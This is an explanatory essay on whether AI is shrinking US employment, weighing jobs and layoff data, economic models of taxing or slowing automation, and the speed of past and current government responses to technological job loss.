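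The job losses and low unemployment rate in the November jobs report are little evidence of AI's effect on employment. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. The biggest losses were in leisure and hospitality, where AI does little of the work, while investment in AI helped manufacturing add 13,000 jobs. Low unemployment is less reassuring when the labour force is shrinking, because people who give up looking for work are not counted as unemployed.

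The unemployment rate for recent graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years before. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), using New York Fed data, reports that the rate has since fallen to 5.2 per cent and that 42.5 per cent of recent graduates with jobs are in work that doesn't usually require a degree. That share was often above 40 per cent long before ChatGPT. Graduates used to have lower unemployment than workers in general, but Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, found that this advantage ended in early 2019, so AI can't have started the trend, though it may be prolonging it.

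The layoff announcements look worse. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, 28 per cent of the total and more than 16 times as many as in October, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). They blamed it for 142,393 cuts from January to November, 160 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, "not just technology companies". That fits Gates's prediction that AI will reach many industries at once.

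Announced job cuts for all reasons fell by 41 per cent over the same period, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in the *Challenger Report*. Cuts that employers did not blame on AI roughly halved, and about half of that fall came from government, which had announced huge cuts in 2025. Even in November, the cuts employers blamed on AI equalled less than 2 per cent of the layoffs American employers make in a typical month.

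The reasons companies give are also unreliable. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is automating than that it hired too many people in 2021, and SIEPR notes that some companies seem to be cutting staff to pay for AI rather than because AI does the work. Some of the cuts are planned for later years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. On the other hand, companies that quietly stop recruiting don't announce it, so these figures exclude the drop in recruitment that the payroll study found.

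### What would separate the two sides by the end of 2028

Gates gives no figure for the next two years, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Gupta expects no imminent, widespread job loss, and he thinks a four-day week could absorb the change if AI did take over a fifth of human work. In *Firm Data on AI*, an international survey that the Atlanta Fed helped to run, executives predicted that AI would reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to forecast whether the gap will grow, stabilise or reverse.

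The unemployment rate is a poor test of Gates's argument because it excludes people who stop looking for work and counts graduates who settle for other jobs as employed. The gap among 22- to 25-year-olds is a better test, but it could keep widening even if AI replaces only beginners. Gates also expects mid-level workers to lose their jobs, so the most informative statistic is the same gap among people in their forties.

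| If the main cause is | Exposed jobs at ages 22–25 | Exposed jobs at ages 41–49 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can do more and more of the work | Fall further behind | Start to fall behind |
| AI that can do only beginners' tasks | Fall further behind or level off | Keep pace |
| Weak hiring in general | Catch up when hiring recovers | Keep pace |

Among workers aged 41 to 49, employment in AI-exposed jobs is currently keeping pace with employment in less exposed jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already sees muted signs of a gap among workers up to 34. Some of that gap will spread to older age groups without any further effect from AI, as the young people whom employers didn't hire in 2023 grow older. None of them will be near 40 by 2028, so their ageing could not explain a gap among workers aged 41 to 49 by then.

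A gap among people in their forties would show that AI was replacing experienced workers, but those workers might still find other jobs. The best test of Gates's claim that total employment will shrink is the share of all Americans aged 25 to 54 who have jobs, which was about 81 per cent in 2024. If AI eliminated a tenth of jobs at a steady pace over ten years and nothing replaced them, that share would fall by about 1.6 percentage points in two years. The Great Recession reduced it by about 5 points, so if there were a recession before the end of 2028, it would be very hard to attribute a 1.6-point fall to AI.

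## How much time people and governments have to adjust

The employment data may not settle the dispute until the end of 2028, when more than a fifth of Gates's decade will have passed. Gates doesn't think governments can wait that long. He tells leaders to act "before unemployment rises sharply", because by the time people have lost their jobs it "will be too late".

### Moving slowly and slowing down

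Gates wants governments to hurry. He writes, "We do not have the luxury of moving slowly," a sentence Gizmodo put in its headline. Out of context it could be read as a call to speed up AI, but in the essay it follows a passage about how slowly governments work, and in the next sentence he asks for a way to build "the right institutions before the disruption forces governments into crisis mode". He would like AI's problems to arrive as late as possible, and would probably support slowing its progress worldwide if he thought anyone could produce a credible plan to do it.

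These positions are compatible. A town that expects a flood can build its levee quickly and still hope that the river rises slowly.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, writes in GeekWire that Gates is right both that the institutions will take years to build and that there is no time to move slowly. Etzioni sees the combination as the problem.

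Gates wants a global body that borrows from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone in 1987, thirteen years after chemists first warned about the damage. If AI spreads as fast as Gates expects, a body that took that long to set up would start work after most of the disruption was over.

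National governments can move faster, and support for people who lose their jobs is mostly a national matter, so it doesn't have to wait for a treaty. Gates mentions the reorganisation of the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Department of Homeland Security, which merged 22 agencies, opened less than 18 months later. It did not work smoothly at first, and twenty years later Congress's auditors still listed parts of its management as high-risk.

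Etzioni would rather use existing agencies. The Food and Drug Administration can rule on AI that diagnoses patients, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue fraud, and the banking regulator can remind banks that they need a proper reason to refuse a mortgage. That would be quicker than founding new bodies, but none of these agencies can help a bookkeeper who has lost her job. For workers like her, Etzioni proposes that Congress tax labour and machines equally and use the money to retrain people and supplement the pay of those who end up in worse jobs. The United States used to pay such a supplement to workers over 50 who lost their jobs to imports, but the programme closed to new applicants in 2022. Reviving it for AI would require a new law and funding, but no new institution.

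### Retirements and layoffs

If people work for 40 years and an occupation has equal numbers of every age, 2.5 per cent of its members retire each year. The occupation can shrink by up to that much each year without layoffs. One that halves in ten years shrinks by about 6.7 per cent a year, since 0.933^10 ≈ 0.5.

The table follows an occupation of 1,000 people that loses half its jobs and hires nobody in the meantime.

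| Time to lose half the jobs | Average fall per year | People who retire | People who must leave some other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12.9% | 125 | 375 |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 250 | 250 |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 500 | none, if the cuts are even |

Over 40 years, everyone in the original group would retire and the occupation could hire 500 young people. The number of people working in American agriculture fell fastest in the quarter-century after the Second World War, by about 3.5 per cent a year. That was too fast to happen through retirement alone, but only about half the pace of an occupation that halves in a decade.

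Besides retiring, people leave occupations because they change careers, fall ill or stop work to look after children. Estimates from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics imply that roughly one worker in ten leaves an occupation each year. At that rate, an occupation could halve in ten years without layoffs, but it would have to cut its hiring by about two-thirds. Beginners would then be hurt most, as the payroll study of young workers found in jobs exposed to AI.

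But turnover depends on workers having other jobs to move to. In the recession of 2007 to 2009, the share of American workers who quit each month fell from about 2 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because fewer employers were hiring. If AI shrinks bookkeeping, loan assessment and paralegal work at the same time, bookkeepers will stay in their jobs, and their employers will have to choose between laying them off and waiting longer for the savings from AI.

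Gates suggests reserving some jobs for people now and "phasing in AI slowly over years or decades". Employers and unions have occasionally agreed to something similar. In 1960, dockworkers on the American west coast accepted new machinery in return for a promise of no layoffs and a $29 million fund, part of which paid for early retirement. This worked for a well-organised union whose employers expected large savings, but few office workers are in that position.

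### The economic case for slower automation

Economists have traditionally advised governments to let a useful machine spread and to compensate the people it harms. Several recent papers argue for slowing its spread for a while instead, usually with a temporary tax.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, picture the economy as a set of islands, each with its own kind of work. A machine arrives that can do the work on some of them, and it keeps getting cheaper. Workers there can leave only gradually, as they find other jobs or learn other skills. Until they do, the machine limits their pay:

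wage = cost of the machine × (1 + tax rate)

In Gates's example of a $20-an-hour worker competing with a robot that costs $10 an hour, a 10 per cent tax on the robot raises the most she can earn in that job from $10 to $11. Protecting her old wage would take a 100 per cent tax. A small tax is still worth having because it does little damage. Doubling the tax doubles the help to workers but roughly quadruples the waste from using people where machines would be cheaper, so the best rate is low but not zero.

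The two economists fitted their model to routine American jobs after 1985. They estimated that only 2.7 per cent of workers left those jobs each year, and that incomes fell by 12 per cent by 2000 and took until 2025 to recover. The best tax in the model was 7.5 to 10 per cent for the first decade, then gradually lower. The initial rate is close to the 7.65 per cent payroll tax that employers pay on most American wages, which Gates and Etzioni both cite as a reason the tax system favours machines.

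Lehr and Restrepo's model supports a robot tax much more strongly than a worldwide slowdown. They found no gain from slower progress in the machines themselves, even without a tax. A tax raises money that the government can share out, whereas slower progress leaves everyone with worse machines. The model leaves out safety, which might still justify a slowdown.

They also applied the model to Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5 per cent over two years from 1990. Cutting them that fast would have made sense only if about 20 per cent of the workers in protected industries could move to other work each year, but they estimated that 3 per cent could.

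Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a reason to slow automation that doesn't depend on wanting a more equal society. A bookkeeper who loses her job may expect to earn a decent living again in five years, but no bank will lend her money against those future earnings. So she runs down her savings, cuts back on food or takes the first job she can find. A company deciding when to automate compares costs and profits at the market interest rate and ignores that it is cutting her income just when she needs it most, so automation happens faster than is efficient.

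In a version of the model fitted to American wages since 1980, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years if the government does nothing and in 22 years under the best policy. Under that policy, workers whose jobs are automated gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent more spending over their lives, while other workers lose 0.19 per cent and future generations lose 0.08 per cent. The overall gain is 0.20 per cent. It was 4 per cent in an earlier draft, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), so the result depends heavily on how the economists set up the model. The economists calculate that wage supplements of about $20,000 for each affected worker would help these workers just as much, but the total cost would be far higher than the United States has budgeted for such schemes.

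*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) argues for a robot tax that lasts only until today's older workers retire. These workers chose their occupations long ago and can't retrain, while young people can still choose work that robots don't do. The government would like to help the older group directly, but it can see only what people earn, not what kind of worker they are, and generous support for routine workers would also attract people who could do something else. A robot tax makes redistribution easier by narrowing the pay gap between routine and non-routine work. Once the older workers have retired, the tax only discourages young people from learning better skills.

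| Model | Who needs the time | Best tax on automation | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | Workers who can change jobs only slowly | 7.5–10% in the first decade | Down to 1% after 35 years at the earliest |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Workers who can't borrow | 5%, rising to 7% | After about 25 years |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Older workers who can't retrain | 7%, then 3%, then 1% | After 30 years |

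In an article for the economics website VoxEU, Guerreiro and his co-authors also make a point very close to Gates's. They say many earlier changes were slow enough for older people to keep their jobs while their children adapted, but automation may now be too fast for that.

*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds that the best robot tax is zero in its main case. But it compares economies that have finished adjusting, and the other models also end with little or no tax.

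All three models in the table assume that displaced workers, or at least their children, have better work to move to. If AI takes over the new jobs as well, a slower transition gives people more years of pay but no better jobs afterward. These papers therefore support Gates's concern about speed but not his forecast that jobs will disappear permanently.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, looks at AI directly and concentrates on retraining. Courses, job centres and employers can take only so many people a year. If too many arrive at once, some give up and leave the workforce permanently. When a technology spreads along an S-curve,

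displaced workers in the peak year ≈ total displaced × κ / 4

where κ is the speed at which it spreads. If AI eventually displaces 17 million Americans, about a tenth of the labour force, and most of the change takes ten years, κ is about 0.44 and nearly 1.9 million people lose their jobs in the worst year. Over 40 years, the peak is about 470,000, although the total is the same.

Companies ignore the queue they create of displaced workers waiting to retrain, so they adopt AI faster than is best for society. The best pace is faster in a country that can retrain more people, so Levy Yeyati would expand retraining first and then let adoption speed up. That may be harder than slowing adoption, because government retraining has a mixed record. His conclusion also depends on people who give up looking for work never returning, but many do return when employers start hiring again.

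### What delay costs

If AI would eventually make a country 10 per cent richer, delaying the whole gain by two years would cost it a fifth of a year's income. Gates expects AI to help small hospitals without specialists catch heart attacks in time, so a delay would also mean more deaths. He wants any tax to spare such uses, but a tax on tokens can't easily do that. In GeekWire, Etzioni compares it to taxing keystrokes. A class of schoolchildren with an AI tutor may use far more tokens, and so be taxed more, than a system that replaces a 40-person call centre.

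Foreign competition matters most for work that companies can send abroad. If the United States taxed AI bookkeeping, a foreign firm could keep American companies' books with untaxed AI. Hotel rooms have to be cleaned on site, so a country could slow the use of hotel robots on its own, though rooms would cost more. Gates lists the effect on trade among the questions about reserved jobs that he can't answer.

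Etzioni also says that a token tax would make Chinese models look cheaper and that governments couldn't collect it. A government can charge the tax where the customer is, as the European Union does with value added tax on foreign digital services, but the tax wouldn't reach a company that runs a free Chinese model on its own computers. Robots are much easier to tax because somebody has to import or build them, and Etzioni says he would sign a robot tax tomorrow.

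### How long earlier responses took

Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Parliament passed the first Factory Act in 1802, to protect apprentices, but hardly anyone enforced it. Britain first appointed paid inspectors in 1833, with four for the whole country. The acts did not cover most factories outside textiles until the 1860s. These laws dealt with hours and child labour, but the handloom weavers' problem was lost income. A royal commission on the weavers reported in 1841, 36 years after their pay had peaked, and offered little beyond advice to find other work.

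American high schools expanded faster, with the share of young people who finished rising from about 9 per cent in 1910 to about half in 1940. Thousands of towns paid for this themselves, without a national plan. The schooling prepared young women for the secretarial jobs that replaced switchboard work, but it did little for a 35-year-old operator who had lost her job.

The New Deal shows how quickly a government can act once it decides to. In November 1933 the Roosevelt administration created the Civil Works Administration, which employed more than four million people by the following January. But this came four years after the stock market crashed. Unemployment insurance took longer. Congress passed the law in 1935, and benefits weren't available in every state until 1939.

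In his December 2026 letter to Congress, Gates cites the Depression work programmes, the G.I. Bill and the response to COVID as evidence that Washington can act on a large scale (Marsano, 2026, *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*). The G.I. Bill is his best precedent because Congress passed it in June 1944, more than a year before the war ended, so colleges and training schemes had money when millions of veterans came home. The COVID response was fast but clumsy. Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits in 2020, largely because many states had not replaced old computer systems that couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's wages. Many people got more than they had earned at work, while others waited weeks for any payment.

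Governments can also prepare for a crisis that doesn't come. US unemployment reached 7.1 per cent in 1961, and many people blamed automation. Congress set up a national commission to study it in 1964. By the time the commission reported in early 1966, unemployment had fallen below 4 per cent, and it stayed at or below 4 per cent until 1970, helped by a large tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War. The commission concluded that technology eliminates jobs but not work. It still recommended a guaranteed minimum income and 500,000 public service jobs, but Congress ignored most of this.

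The false alarm of the 1960s did little harm because the response was mostly a report. A false alarm about AI would do a lot of harm if governments had already banned it from large parts of the economy, but little if they had only collected better data and repaired their benefit systems.

### What governments had done by December 2026

Most of the American response so far consists of proposals. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 told the Labor Department to set up an AI workforce research hub and use existing funds for some rapid retraining. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers to state whether AI or automation caused a mass layoff. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reported that in July 2026 two senators, one from each party, called for better data on AI's effects.

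Some governments had taken firmer steps before Gates's essay, though not always because of AI. Beraja and Zorzi note that South Korea reduced its tax credits for automation and that Nevada taxed self-driving vehicles. Singapore gives citizens aged 40 and over money for courses and, since 2025, an allowance while they train full-time.

Congress became more active in the autumn. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net for workers* (2026) describes a series of bills, many of them about training. Senator Mark Kelly proposed an AI Horizon Fund for training and a stronger safety net. Supporters quoted in the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) said the industry would pay for it. None of these bills was law when Gates wrote to Congress in December. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more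 willing to regulate AI but warned that regulation might take time.

Private groups have filled part of the gap. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US, a nonprofit with more than $500 million, is starting retraining programmes with officials in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who runs it, also chairs the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce with Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House. The commission plans to publish its advice over about a year. *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a separate private task force, backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, wants action on its 19 recommendations within 12 to 24 months.

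In his letter, Gates asks Congress to fund retraining, track job losses from AI and consider tax changes in its first 100 days. His forecast is a little milder than in his August essay, where he wrote that many jobs would disappear "forever". In the letter, as Marsano quotes it, he says many will disappear, "some permanently".

The most detailed plan for a sudden rise in unemployment comes from Senator Ron Wyden. His bill would let people claim unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, instead of the current maximum of 26, if the unemployment rate reached 8.5 per cent, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). Because the extension would be automatic, Congress wouldn't have to predict what AI will do, and the extension would cost nothing if unemployment stayed below that level. But national unemployment has reached 8.5 per cent in only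 four downturns since the Second World War. For the rate to rise that far from November's 4.0 per cent, more than seven million more people would have to be out of work and looking for a job. The bill would also cover more kinds of workers, which matters because under the usual rules a graduate who has never been hired can't claim at all.
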